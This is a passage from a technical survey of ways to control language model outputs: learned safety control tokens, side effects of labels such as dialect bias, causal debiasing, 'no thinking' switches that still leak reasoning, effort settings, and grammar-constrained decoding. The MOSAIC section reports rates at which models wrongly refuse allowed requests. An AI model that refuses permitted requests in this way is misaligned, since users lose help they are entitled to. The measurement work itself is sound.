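Castillo and colleagues point out that a developer who builds a few labels into pretraining has to repeat the pretraining to add another. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *MOSAIC* by learning control tokens for a finished model. Each safety rule gets a prefix of up to five learned vectors, which serve as its tokens. Training adjusts only these vectors, about 20,000 numbers per rule for an 8-billion-parameter model. An operator can then put the tokens for "no alcohol" and "no betting" before a child's messages and omit them for an adult.

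Training raises the probability of a fixed refusal when a request breaks an active rule. For any other request, it penalises differences between the model's next-token probabilities with and without the control tokens. Peng and colleagues also train the model on combinations of rules. The number of combinations doubles with each new rule, so they set a fixed budget for pairs, triples and so on.

They tested rules on addiction, alcohol, betting, horror and sex, using requests that ordinary chat models answer. GPT-5 judged whether each response was a refusal. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter model, compared with a written instruction that describes the forbidden subjects:

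| Active rules | Forbidden requests refused, tokens | Allowed requests refused, tokens | Forbidden requests refused, instruction | Allowed requests refused, instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 4.3% | 76.7% | 10.2% |
| 2 | 99.8% | 4.3% | 62.0% | 13.6% |
| 3 | 100.0% | 2.0% | 51.7% | 11.2% |
| 4 | 100.0% | 1.8% | 44.5% | 13.9% |

With the tokens, a 3-billion-parameter model refused at least 99.3% of forbidden requests. It refused 8.4% of allowed requests with one rule and 2.9% with four.

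Surprisingly, adding rules reduced mistaken refusals. Peng and colleagues think that training on combinations makes the tokens' boundary more precise. The test may also have become easier. When only the betting rule is active, the allowed requests include ones about alcohol, horror, sex and addiction, which are easy to confuse with forbidden ones, but only one such subject is still allowed when four rules are active.

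The training has to include combinations of tokens. When Peng and colleagues trained the tokens for each rule separately and then used them together, the refusal rate fell to around 50% with two rules and 33% with three, which is what one would expect if only one rule took effect.

The test set had about 100 requests per subject. Even a system that passed 500 independent requests without an error could have a true failure rate of 0.6%. The test requests were also ordinary, with no deliberate attempts to get around the rules.

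### What else the label carries

Conditioning on a label makes a model more likely to produce whatever tends to occur with that label in the training data. If the people or programs that label text often mark harmless text in a dialect as toxic, a "non-toxic" token will make the model less likely to write in that dialect.

Suppose that 2% of texts are in some dialect and that a classifier marks half of them as toxic, compared with 5% of other texts. Among the texts with a "non-toxic" label, the dialect's share is then about 1.1%, so the label has nearly halved it. With guidance at a strength of 3, the share would be about 0.3%. (These numbers are invented.)

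In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) found this pattern in GPT-2 with four methods of reducing toxicity. None of the methods was a plain control token, but GeDi comes close. It steers the main model with a smaller one. According to *Language Detoxification with Attribute-Discriminative Latent Space* (2022), the smaller model trains on text with a "toxic" or "non-toxic" token in front, as Gehman and colleagues' model did.

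Xu and colleagues measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. Before steering, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on harmless tweets in African-American English as on equivalent tweets in what they call White-Aligned English. With GeDi at its strongest setting, it was almost 400 times as high on the African-American English tweets as on the White-Aligned English ones. Another method doubled the perplexity of harmless tweets in White-Aligned English but quadrupled that of harmless tweets mentioning minorities.

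Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labels. Annotators who don't know African-American English often misjudge it as toxic, and words such as "gay" and "Muslim" appear in a lot of abuse directed at those groups. They expect models like CTRL to have the same bias, though they didn't test one.

Deleting text doesn't avoid this, because the filter relies on the same kind of classifier. Welbl and colleagues found that filtering harmed predictions of text about women more than of text about men, and of African-American English more than of White-Aligned English. Labelling leaves African-American English in the training data, so the model may still read it well, even if it seldom writes it under the "good" token.

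An automatic toxicity score can hide the damage that detoxifying a model does. Perspective rated some outputs from Welbl and colleagues' most strictly filtered model as toxic, and 30% of those outputs contained the word "gay". Human raters judged most of the highest-scoring outputs from strongly detoxified models to be harmless, so a developer who kept trying to lower the score would mostly remove harmless text.

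Codes for a text's source have similar side effects. In *BOLD*, Dhamala, Krishna and colleagues (2021) gave CTRL and other models the beginnings of Wikipedia sentences about people, professions, religions and political ideologies. CTRL wrote emotionally or socially slanted text more often under its codes for personal thoughts and opinions than under its Wikipedia code. A user who chooses an opinion code for its informal style also gets the prejudices of the people who wrote the training posts.

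### Separating an attribute from what accompanies it

Hu and Li (2022), in *A Causal Lens for Controllable Text Generation*, describe the problem as the difference between observing an attribute and setting it. Let $a$ be the attribute, such as positive sentiment, and $z$ a *confounder*, something that affects both the attribute and the text, such as the kind of business a review is about. An ordinary conditional model learns

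$$p(x \mid a) = \sum_z p(x \mid a, z)\,p(z \mid a)$$

The last factor is the source of the side effects. If half of all reviews are about restaurants, and 90% of those are positive but only 10% of the others are, then 90% of positive reviews are about restaurants. A user who asks for a positive review will usually get one about a restaurant. Hu and Li instead aim for

$$p(x \mid do(a)) = \sum_z p(x \mid a, z)\,p(z)$$

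where $do(a)$ means that someone has set the attribute from outside. The confounder now keeps its overall frequency, so only half of the positive reviews are about restaurants.

They tested this on Yelp reviews with the same 90% correlation. Their model infers a hidden vector for the confounder from each review. During training, it also rewrites reviews with the opposite sentiment, and a loss term penalizes changes to that vector. Only about 10,000 of the 510,000 training reviews had labels for the type of business.

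| Model | Correct sentiment | Business type follows sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conditional model | 79.1% | 78.7% |
| Causal model without the balancing penalties | 91.1% | 89.2% |
| Full causal model | 96.3% | 59.8% |

A value of 50% in the last column would mean that sentiment and business type are unrelated. The middle row shows that match rates alone can be misleading, because training that model to satisfy a sentiment classifier raised its match rate by 12 points but made the side effect worse. The full model improved both measures, but its text was less fluent than the ordinary model's in a second experiment, which used biographies.

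Hu and Li also suggest reweighting, which can be applied to existing models. Each text gets the weight $p(a)/p(a \mid z)$. In the restaurant example, the weight is 0.5/0.1 = 5 for a positive review of another business and 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 for a positive restaurant review. The two groups of positive reviews then count equally.

Both remedies require someone to identify the confounder and label at least some examples of it. Correcting for business type, for example, does not correct for dialect. Xu and colleagues recommend better annotation, which costs more, and training methods that tolerate biased labels, which they say are still far from perfect. The penalty in MOSAIC needs no list of confounders, because it discourages any change in how the model answers allowed requests, but it is reliable only for requests similar to those in its training data.

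### Labels for factual accuracy

A developer might use the same technique against invented facts by labelling training texts as "accurate" or "faithful to the source". Such a label can change how a model writes, but it can't supply facts the model hasn't learned.

A user asks a model when a small company was founded (the numbers are again invented). The model's training has narrowed the year only to 1987, 1988 or 1989, each equally likely. Without a label, the model names one of these years 90% of the time and says "the late 1980s" 10% of the time, so it is right 40% of the time. By Bayes' rule, an "accurate" label multiplies the probability of each answer by the model's estimate of the chance that the answer is accurate. That estimate is 1/3 for each exact year and 1 for "the late 1980s".

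| Setting | Names an exact year | Says "the late 1980s" | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 90% | 10% | 40% |
| "Accurate" label | 75% | 25% | 50% |
| "Accurate" label, guidance strength 3 | 25% | 75% | 83% |

At the higher strength, the label doubles the accuracy only by making the answers vaguer. When the model names a year, it is still right only one time in three. The label favours all three years equally because the model has no information that would distinguish them. This would happen even if every training text labelled "accurate" were completely correct.

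A model can follow a "faithful" label more easily when it has a source document to summarise. Copied sentences rarely make claims that the document doesn't, so summaries with that label will often copy from the document and leave things out, and the model can learn to do both. That is useful if the document is right. But a summary that repeats a wrong founding date from the document is still faithful, and a checker that compares the two will pass it.

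## Does a "no thinking" switch stop a model from reasoning?

Many current language models can write out step-by-step reasoning before they answer. This usually makes them better at hard problems, but it takes time, and users pay for the extra tokens. A *hybrid model* therefore has two modes that share one set of weights, and a side input selects between them. With thinking on, the model writes its reasoning between special opening and closing markers, then writes the answer. With thinking off, users expect a direct answer.

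The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how developers trained such a switch into one open model family. They started with a model that already reasoned and trained it further on examples with and without reasoning. Most examples with reasoning had a "think" flag in the prompt, while those without had a "no think" flag in the prompt and an empty reasoning block in the response. This is conditional training, with the presence of reasoning as the attribute.

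There are two ways to turn thinking off in these models. A user can type the "no think" flag, which is a soft constraint because it relies on the model having learned to respond with an empty thinking block. Or the chat software can write the empty block itself and let the model continue from there. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that the off setting in Qwen3's software works the second way.

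Other models use different signals. According to *S1Arena-MM* (2026), Qwen3.8-27B has an extra prompt line that sets the reasoning effort, and Gemma 4 has a thinking flag. An empty thinking block alone doesn't reproduce the mode that the developers trained. When the researchers kept these models' thinking prompts but forced the block to be empty, accuracy on images and video was 2.0 to 6.4 points lower than with the official off setting.

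### What "off" could promise

Someone who turns thinking off might expect any of these:

- The reasoning block is empty.
- The answer is short.
- The model does not reason.

The software can guarantee an empty reasoning block because it writes both markers before the model generates anything. To stop the model from opening another block later, the software would also need a token mask on the opening marker. Whether the model answers briefly and without reasoning depends on what it has learned to do after an empty block. Every token still has a positive probability at that point, so the model can still write a page of reasoning.

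The meaning of "does not reason" is also less clear. A worked solution to a maths problem is reasoning, but it is also a normal way to answer. And a network might do some of its reasoning in internal calculations, which a checker that reads only the text can't detect.

### Reasoning in the visible answer

*Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen3-8B in both modes with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model without a thinking mode. The tests were MATH500 (maths problems), AIME24 (problems from a hard American school competition) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). The last column counts words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively" across all of a model's answers, since these often show a model reconsidering its work.

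| Test | Model and mode | Accuracy | Tokens per answer | Reflection words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Qwen3, on | 92.8% | 4,384 | 83,703 |
| MATH500 | Qwen3, off | 82.9% | 958 | 646 |
| MATH500 | Plain model | 59.9% | 703 | 0 |
| AIME24 | Qwen3, on | 63.3% | 11,395 | 12,184 |
| AIME24 | Qwen3, off | 24.0% | 4,062 | 184 |
| AIME24 | Plain model | 6.7% | 1,729 | 0 |
| GPQA | Qwen3, on | 59.1% | 7,451 | 66,152 |
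| GPQA | Qwen3, off | 47.9% | 1,365 | 616 |
| GPQA | Plain model | 30.2% | 775 | 0 |

Turning thinking off shortened the answers by 64% to 82% and removed more than 98% of the reflection words, but on AIME24 the answers were still more than twice as long as the plain model's. On one problem about a triangle inside a circle, Qwen3-8B left the thinking block empty but worked through several steps in the visible answer, wrote that something was "not correct", and ended with 51. With thinking on, it found the right answer, 113.

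To check whether such words indicated real reasoning, Wang and colleagues used another language model, GPT-OSS-20B, to judge answers from three sizes of Qwen3. With Qwen3's thinking off, GPT-OSS-20B found reasoning in the visible text of 92% to 100% of answers, depending on the model size and test.

The switch's match rate depends heavily on what the checker tests for. In the AIME24 run that the judge assessed, Qwen3-8B used 24 reflection words across all its answers with thinking off, compared with 23,222 with thinking on. Yet the judge found visible reasoning in 98% of the answers with thinking off. The match rate would be near 100% if the checker tested only for an empty thinking block, and at most 2% if it tested for an absence of reasoning.

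The judge's result doesn't show that the switch is broken, though. The prompt in the triangle example asked the model to "reason step by step", which contradicts the switch, so the model may have followed the prompt. The plain model might also have written shorter answers for reasons unrelated to hybrid training.

In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues avoided comparing different models by training three copies of one base model on 80,000 examples each. One copy saw only examples with reasoning, one saw only direct answers, and a hybrid saw a mixture of the two. On MATH500 with thinking off, the hybrid averaged 2,971 tokens and 77% accuracy, while the direct-answer copy averaged 430 tokens and 53%. The difference in length was smaller on AIME24, where the hybrid averaged 854 tokens and the direct-answer copy 583. Training on reasoning therefore changed what the model did with thinking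 off, and on MATH500 the extra text probably helped it find correct answers.

### Training a cleaner switch

Wang and colleagues identified four changes to training that shortened the answers with thinking off:

- **More examples.** With 140,000 examples, MATH500 answers averaged 776 tokens, fairly close to the 609 of the baseline.
- **Different questions for each mode.** Answers were shorter when no question appeared both with and without reasoning. With 40,000 examples they averaged 942 tokens, and accuracy hardly changed.
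- **A moderately larger share of direct answers.** This had little effect on accuracy in either mode.
- **Training in two phases.** The model first learned from reasoning examples alone and then from the mixture. With 20,000 examples, this cut the average from 2,214 to 870 tokens on MATH500 and from 5,654 to 1,847 on AIME24.

They suggest that the reasoning examples dominate training when everything is mixed from the start. In the second phase, a model that can already reason only has to learn when to do so. They didn't test this explanation separately.

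Their final recipe used two phases and 140,000 examples. It kept both kinds of answer for each question, because using each question only once would have left too little data. Compared with ordinary mixed training on 80,000 examples, it shortened MATH500 answers with thinking off from 1,085 to 585 tokens and reduced the number of reflection words from 5,917 to 522, while accuracy stayed at about 63%.

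That result didn't carry over to MMLU-STEM, a test of science and mathematics knowledge. The recipe again halved the length of the answers, from 2,014 to 957 tokens, but accuracy fell from 81% to 61%, apparently because the model lost the benefit of the leaked reasoning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has no thinking mode, did better than the improved "off" mode, scoring 66% with 427 tokens.

### Separate weights for each mode

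One set of weights may be unable to keep the two modes separate, however good the training data. *Path-Lock Expert* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives each mode some weights of its own. Each layer of a typical language model has an attention part, which combines information from different positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. Path-Lock Expert has two copies of every feed-forward part, one per mode, and the modes share everything else.

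The last mode token in the input determines which copy runs in every layer for the whole response. During training, an example with reasoning changes only the "on" copy and the shared weights. The model is about 1.67 times as large as the original but does no more computation per token, because only one copy runs at a time.

This design guarantees which weights will run. What those weights write is still a learned tendency, as the AIME24 results with thinking off show:

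| Starting model | Method | Accuracy | Tokens per answer | Reflection words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 2025 training recipe | 35.3% | 8,665 | 6.01 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Path-Lock Expert | 44.7% | 4,101 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2025 training recipe | 3.3% | 1,037 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Path-Lock Expert | 26.0% | 1,329 | 0.02 |

The Qwen3 version became more accurate, and its answers were less than half as long. But at 4,101 tokens they were still hardly direct, and about as long as what Qwen3-8B wrote with its ordinary switch off. The low count of reflection words is also partly due to the training data, because Wang and colleagues removed direct answers that contained such words. As in the politeness study, the same rule was used to filter the training data and to score the results.

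The Qwen2.5 comparison is harder to interpret. The baseline's accuracies on MATH500 and MMLU-STEM match those in the 2025 study to two decimal places, and that study used different training data. If the baseline figures come from that study's model, some of the improvement may be due to better data. On GPQA, the Qwen2.5 version of Path-Lock Expert used no reflection words but wrote longer answers than the baseline, averaging 3,857 tokens compared with 2,910.

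Models that reasoned more before training still leaked more reasoning after it when thinking was off. Wang and colleagues think the habit persists in the attention weights, which both modes share. Harder training problems with longer reasoning also increased the leakage, though they raised accuracy too for the Qwen3 version.

### Later training can change what "off" means

Developers sometimes train a hybrid model further with thinking off, hoping to get better answers without long reasoning. In *Thinking Leakage*, Liu and Honavar (2026) investigated where the improvements come from. They trained Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and MiniCPM4.1-8B with three methods: reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers, imitation of written-out reasoning, and self-distillation, in which a model learns from a frozen copy of itself. They then tested the models on 120 competition problems, with 16 attempts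 at each.

To measure how far training had moved the "off" mode, they looked at the models' internal activity. At every token, each layer of a network produces a long vector of numbers. Liu and Honavar averaged these vectors at layer 20 of the original model, separately for the two modes, and took the difference:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{on}} - \bar{h}_{\text{off}}$$

This gives a scale where the original "off" mode is 0 and the original "on" mode is 1. When training with thinking off improved accuracy, it generally also moved the "off" mode up this scale, and the answers contained more reflection words. On Qwen3-8B, reinforcement learning more than halved the distance between the two modes, mostly by moving the "off" mode.

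To test whether the shift causes the better answers or only accompanies them, Liu and Honavar intervened in both directions. They first added a multiple of $v$ to the layer's output at every generated token in the original models, with thinking off. Without any training, the best multiple produced 92% to 110% of the best trained version's accuracy gain.

They then did the reverse with trained models, subtracting just enough of $v$ to return the average position to 0. Let $A_0$ be the original model's accuracy with thinking off, $A_1$ the trained model's, and $A_1'$ the trained model's after the subtraction. The share of the gain that depends on the shift is

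$$\lambda = \frac{A_1 - A_1'}{A_1 - A_0}$$

In an invented example, training raises accuracy from 25% to 45% and the subtraction lowers it to 33%, which removes 12 of the 20 points gained, a share of 60%. In nine trained versions that had improved and moved towards "on", the share ranged from 42% to 79%.

The accuracy loss does not seem to come mainly from general damage to the network. The subtraction made the output more repetitive, but most of the loss remained among responses that ended normally. Changes of the same size in a random direction had almost no effect on accuracy. Two trained versions had become less accurate and moved away from "on", and when the same procedure pushed their activity back towards "on", their accuracy rose.

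The percentages are shares of an accuracy gain, so 79% doesn't mean that 79% of answers contained reasoning. They are measured from the original "off" mode, so they leave out any reasoning that mode already did. Liu and Honavar point out that the rest of the gain may also depend on reasoning, since a single direction may not capture all of it. Their evidence comes from three fairly small models and one kind of problem.

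Leakage is unsurprising when a model is trained to imitate written-out reasoning with thinking off, since this practically teaches it to leak. It is more surprising after reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers rather than displays of reasoning, yet the share was still around half. A likely explanation is that visible reasoning leads to more correct answers, so training reinforces it. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) also attributes a large part of the improvement from reinforcement learning to leaked thinking, based on changes to weights and attention as well as internal activity.

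Many users will welcome the improved accuracy. But further training can substantially change how the model behaves under the same "off" setting, so a match rate measured before that training may no longer hold.

### Effort settings and enforced limits

Many commercial models now have a setting with several levels of effort instead of a simple switch. The makers' documentation distinguishes between these settings and limits on the number of tokens:

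| Maker | Setting that influences reasoning | Limit that stops generation | Can users turn thinking off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Effort, from low to max | Maximum total tokens | Not in Claude Opus 5.5; in Claude Haiku 5.5, at high effort or below |
| OpenAI | Reasoning effort | Maximum output tokens | Not in GPT-6.2 Astra or GPT-6.2 Sol |
| Google | Thinking level, or a token budget in older models | Maximum output tokens | Not in Gemini 3 Pro or Gemini 3.1 Pro |

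Anthropic's *Effort* describes the effort setting as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget" and notes that Claude still thinks about sufficiently difficult problems at low effort. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* adds that the software writes the effort value into the prompt, so it is a side input much like the politeness token. According to Anthropic, effort affects every token in the response, including the visible text, whether or not thinking is on. For Claude Fable 5.2, however, Anthropic says effort barely changes the length of replies and advises users who want shorter ones to ask for them in the prompt.

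OpenAI likewise describes its effort setting as guiding how much the model thinks. Google's older Gemini 2.5 models accept a budget of thinking tokens, which Google Cloud's *Thinking* describes as a soft limit. With a budget of zero, Gemini 2.5 Flash returns no separate thoughts, but according to the documentation, "reasoning-style text might still be present" in the answer. Wang and colleagues measured the same kind of leakage in Qwen3.

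By contrast, software enforces the limit on total tokens by counting them and stopping generation at the maximum, whatever the model was about to write. Google's *Gemini thinking* calls this "a hard cutoff enforced by the infrastructure". The cutoff guarantees a maximum length, but nothing about the answer. All three companies count reasoning towards the limit, and OpenAI and Google warn that a response can end before any visible text appears. OpenAI recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens at first.

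*The Coupling Tax* (2026) measured how a tight limit on response length affects accuracy on 1,319 school maths problems. With thinking on and a limit of 256 tokens, 98.6% of Qwen3-8B's responses hit the limit and accuracy was 18.0%. The responses that finished within the limit were all correct. With thinking off and the same limit, accuracy was 87.5%. Accuracy with thinking on caught up only at a limit of 2,048 tokens.

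Software that runs open models can instead limit only the length of the reasoning block. When the model reaches the limit, the software writes the closing marker, and the model answers from whatever reasoning it has finished. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* notes that the developers never directly trained the model to answer from unfinished reasoning, and that this ability emerged from training on both thinking and non-thinking modes. Such a limit can be necessary because some models don't stop reasoning on their own. In the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), small Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models never closed the block themselves on a noticeable share of prompts, so the evaluators forced it closed after about 32,000 tokens.

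Asking for a token limit in the prompt is much less reliable. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) gave the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 budgets from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens and told it to stay within 100 tokens of each. The model used about 8,000 tokens whatever the budget.

Even after the block is closed, the model can continue reasoning in the visible answer, as Qwen3 often did after an empty block. A limit on total tokens restricts that reasoning too, so *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) limited the whole response in its experiments. At the limit, the software closed the block if it was still open and then wrote "Final Answer:", which left the model little to do but answer.

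## What do decoding constraints guarantee, and at what cost?

Unlike a control token, a token mask can rule out a bad output, because it removes forbidden tokens before the decoder picks one. Developers mostly use masks for text that another program has to read, such as code or JSON, a standard format for labelled data.

### How a token mask works

Suppose a program needs to know which German word for "you" suits a sentence, and it can read only two answers, `{"form": "du"}` and `{"form": "Sie"}`. If a language model writes the answer under a mask, each step goes like this:

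1. A *parser*, a program that checks text against a set of rules called a grammar, reads the text so far. After `{"form": "`, the rules require one of the two pronouns.
2. The software removes every token that can't lead to a valid text.
3. It divides the remaining probabilities by their total, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. The decoder picks a token, and the parser moves on.

Suppose the model gives *Sie* a probability of 0.30 and *du* 0.10, and spreads the other 0.60 over words such as "polite". The mask removes those other words, and dividing the two remaining probabilities by their sum, 0.40, gives *Sie* 0.75 and *du* 0.25.

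Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification*, define the allowed tokens precisely. If $L$ is the set of valid texts, $V$ the vocabulary and $x$ the text so far, the allowed set is

$$A(x) = \{\,v \in V : xvy \in L \text{ for some continuation } y\,\}$$

A token therefore has to leave a way to finish, and the model may stop only when the text is already valid. An allowed token then gets the probability

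$$q(x_i \mid x_{<i}) = \frac{p(x_i \mid x_{<i})}{Z_i}$$

where $Z_i$ is the total probability of the allowed tokens, or 0.40 in the example.

Tokens rarely match the units of a grammar. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a formula language with operators called `bvand`, `bvor` and `bvlshr`. If the model has written `b` and then `v`, all three are still possible, so the software has to keep track of the half-written operator. Bans have the same problem, because a mask that removes only the token "bad" doesn't stop the model from writing "b" and then "ad".

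Checking every token separately would also be slow, since Gemma 3 has a vocabulary of 262,000 tokens. Li and colleagues work out in advance which parser states accept which tokens, so their software checks the state only once per step. On programming languages, it computes masks up to 700 times as fast as earlier tools, and generation runs almost as fast as without a mask.

### When the guarantee holds

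Decoding constraints let the model stop only at a valid text, so every finished text is valid, whatever the prompt contains and however badly the model was trained. This guarantee holds only if the rule is the right one, a valid text exists, the mask is exact, and generation finishes before the length limit.

A mask that bans *du*, *dich* and *dir* doesn't make German polite, because the informal command *Ruf mich zurück* contains none of them. Even a complete grammar can omit a rule the user needs. In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) had models write settings files in TOML format. The grammar allows a file to define the same setting twice, but programs that read TOML reject such a file. Without a mask, Qwen2.5-32B wrote 102 faulty files out of 1,000, and 66 of them defined a setting twice. With a mask for the full grammar, 6.6%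 of its files were still faulty, as one would expect if the mask prevented every other kind of error.

If the rules contradict each other, no valid text exists, and the mask removes every token at the first step. Even with consistent rules, the mask can remove every token if the decoder first keeps only the 40 most likely, since the rules may allow none of those 40. The software then has to report an error or relax either the cutoff or the mask.

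An inexact mask that lets invalid tokens through breaks the guarantee. Li and colleagues report that SynCode, a popular tool, does this because it saves time by examining only the first two grammatical units in each token. A mask that removes too much keeps the guarantee but makes some good texts impossible. Some rules probably have no fast exact mask. One example is the rule that the text must be a formula with a solution, which Lin and colleagues used in their argument about the limits of next-token models.

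Most grammars also allow texts of any length, so a model can follow the rules without ever finishing. Biagiola and colleagues gave models 1,000 tokens or 300 seconds to write a function in TypeScript, a programming language. With a mask for TypeScript's syntax and data types, Gemma 2 2B ran out of tokens or time on about 6% of the tasks in one benchmark, compared with 0.1% without the mask. An unfinished program won't run, even if it has followed every rule so far. A mask can prevent this by also removing any token after which no valid ending would fit in the remaining space, much like the keyword method of Pascual and colleagues.

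Commercial providers make similar promises. OpenAI's service accepts a *schema*, which describes the fields the JSON must contain. According to OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, the older "JSON mode" ensures only valid JSON, while Structured Outputs also ensures that the output follows the schema. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* states that the model "will reliably produce valid JSON matching the supplied schema".

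The same announcement includes an exception, a sample response in which the model declines the request and returns only an apology in a separate "refusal" field. The response's status is "stop", which normally marks a completed answer, so a program that checks only the status would try to read data that isn't there. The limit on output tokens also still applies, and an object cut off halfway isn't valid JSON.

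### Words that must appear

Masks work well for rules that forbid something. Requiring a translation to contain a certain word is harder, because almost any beginning can still lead to a text with that word in it. A mask would only prevent the model from stopping before the word appears, so the model could write a whole sentence without the word and then add it at the end.

*Grid beam search*, which Hokamp and Liu introduced in 2017, deals with this by keeping several beams, each holding the best partial translations that contain a given amount of the required material, from none to all of it. A translation with an unlikely required word therefore competes only with others that contain the same amount. At each step, the search extends a partial translation either freely or with the next piece of a required word, which moves it to a later beam. The final translation comes from the last beam,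 where all the required material is present.

The computation grows with the number of required words. *Dynamic beam allocation* (Post and Vilar, 2018) instead uses one beam of fixed size and divides its slots among the groups at each step.

Dinu, Mathur and colleagues compared this method with a side input in *Training Neural Machine Translation To Apply Terminology Constraints* (2019). Translation companies keep lists of required terms, such as *Lo Squalo* for the film *Jaws* in Italian. Dinu and colleagues put the required German term into the English sentence, either in place of the English term or after it, as in the training sentence "All alternates *Stellvertreter* shall be elected for one term". A second input marked each word as ordinary text, an English term or a German term.

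Such hints are a soft constraint. The training data included them only where the human translation contained the term, so the network learned to copy them. The test used terms that were new to the network.

The tests used terms from Wiktionary and from IATE, the European Union's terminology database, with a beam size of five. 99% of translations finished within the time given.

| Method | Wiktionary terms used | IATE terms used | BLEU change, Wiktionary | BLEU change, IATE | Time |
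|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No terms supplied | 76.9% | 76.3% | – | – | 0.19 s |
| Dynamic beam allocation | 99.5% | 82.0% | −0.2 | −0.5 | 0.68 s |
| Hint after the English term | 90.7% | 92.9% | +0.9 | +0.2 | 0.19 s |
| Hint in place of the English term | 93.4% | 94.5% | +0.3 | +0.2 | 0.19–0.20 s |

The enforced method missed fewer Wiktionary terms than the hints did (about 4 of 884, compared with 58 to 82), but more IATE terms (about 81 of 452, compared with 25 to 32).

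The method is supposed to enforce its terms, but it missed 18% of them with a beam size of 5. When Dinu and colleagues raised the beam size to 20, it used 99% of the IATE terms, though far more slowly, so the search caused most of the misses. They don't analyse the misses, but a likely cause is that a long term takes several tokens to write. A term of seven tokens has eight stages of completion, counting zero, and a beam of five can't hold a candidate for each. If the search drops the candidates that contain part of the term, the software returns the best translation it has left. A hard constraint, in the sense used here, would require it to return an error instead.

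The enforced method also took more than three times as long, and it could damage the sentence around the term. For a report that police had managed to arrest four people, the list required *Festnahme*, the noun for "arrest". The decoder added the noun to a sentence that already used the verb, producing *Festnahme festzunehmen*, roughly "arrest to arrest". The network with hints used only the verb, which counts as a miss, although a reader would still learn about the arrests.

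Enforcing a term can also produce the wrong German ending. In one example, the list gave *humanitär* for "humanitarian", but the sentence needed *humanitären Situation*. The enforced method inserted *humanitär* unchanged and left out the word for "situation", while the network with hints added the right ending. When Dinu and colleagues included more sentences where the term needed a different form, enforcement lowered BLEU by 0.9 points on Wiktionary terms and 1.3 on IATE terms. Hints placed after the English term left BLEU unchanged on Wiktionary terms and raised it by 0.4 on IATE terms.

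### How masking distorts the probabilities

Masks can also force unlikely text, even when the search works perfectly. Özgü and colleagues illustrate this with a model that writes five digits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, so all 32 strings are equally likely. The rule allows only 00000 and the 16 strings that start with 1.

Ideally, the rule would remove the 15 forbidden strings and leave the other 17 equally likely, at 1/17 each. The mask instead gives 00000 a probability of 1/2 and each of the other 16 allowed strings 1/32. It allows both digits at the start, so half of all texts start with 0. It then permits only zeros in those texts, so they all become 00000.

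The division in step 3 of the masking procedure is responsible. Over a whole valid text $y$, masking gives

$$q(y) = \frac{p(y)}{Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n}$$

For 00000, $Z$ is 1 at the first digit and 1/2 at each of the other four, so the product is 1/16 and masking makes the string 16 times as likely. For 10000, every $Z$ is 1, so masking leaves its probability unchanged. Masking therefore gives the biggest boost to texts along which the model gave the most probability to tokens that break the rule.

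Greedy decoding can fail in the same way. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) sketches a case where the model gives high probability to "great" and "huge", but the grammar allows neither. The remaining words are all unlikely, and the decoder picks "real" because it is slightly more likely than the others. The sentence then ends with "real disaster", when the right answer within the grammar was "major success".

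To correct the distortion, let $R(x)$ be the probability that the model would end with a valid text if it continued freely from $x$. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the next token, given that the whole text turns out valid, is

$$p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, \text{valid}) = p(x_i \mid x_{<i}) \cdot \frac{R(x_{\le i})}{R(x_{<i})}$$

In the example, $R$ is 17/32 before the first digit, because 17 of the 32 strings are valid. After a 0 it is 1/16, and after a 1 it is 1. The corrected probability of starting with 0 is

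$$\frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{1/16}{17/32} = \frac{1}{17}$$

Multiplying the formula over all positions cancels every $R$ except the first and last, and $R$ is 1 for a finished valid text. Each valid text then has probability $p(y)$ divided by 17/32, so the relative probabilities of valid texts don't change. A plain mask has the same effect as rounding every nonzero $R$ up to 1.

### Estimating the chance of a valid ending

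Calculating $R$ exactly is usually infeasible, for the reasons Pachet and Roy proved. Generating whole texts and discarding the invalid ones gives the right probabilities, but it discards most texts if the model rarely follows the rule. Several methods estimate $R$ instead.

*Controllable Text Generation with Neurally-Decomposed Oracle* (Meng, Peng and colleagues, 2022) trains a second, usually smaller network to guide decoding. The method, NADO, samples texts from the main model and runs a checker on each. The second network learns to predict the checker's result from each partial text, and the decoder multiplies the main model's probabilities by these predictions. The checker can be a classifier, so the method also works for attributes like formality, which no grammar can describe.

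Meng and colleagues also prove a limit on how far errors in the estimates can move the output distribution from the ideal one. If every estimate is within a factor $\delta$ of the truth, the KL divergence from the ideal distribution for a text of $n$ tokens is less than $(2n+2)\ln\delta$. For 20 tokens and errors of up to 10%, the limit is 4 nats. If the estimates are also consistent, meaning that the estimate for the beginning of a text equals the average over its possible next tokens, the limit falls to $2\ln\delta$, or 0.19 nats at any length. They therefore added a penalty for inconsistency to the training.

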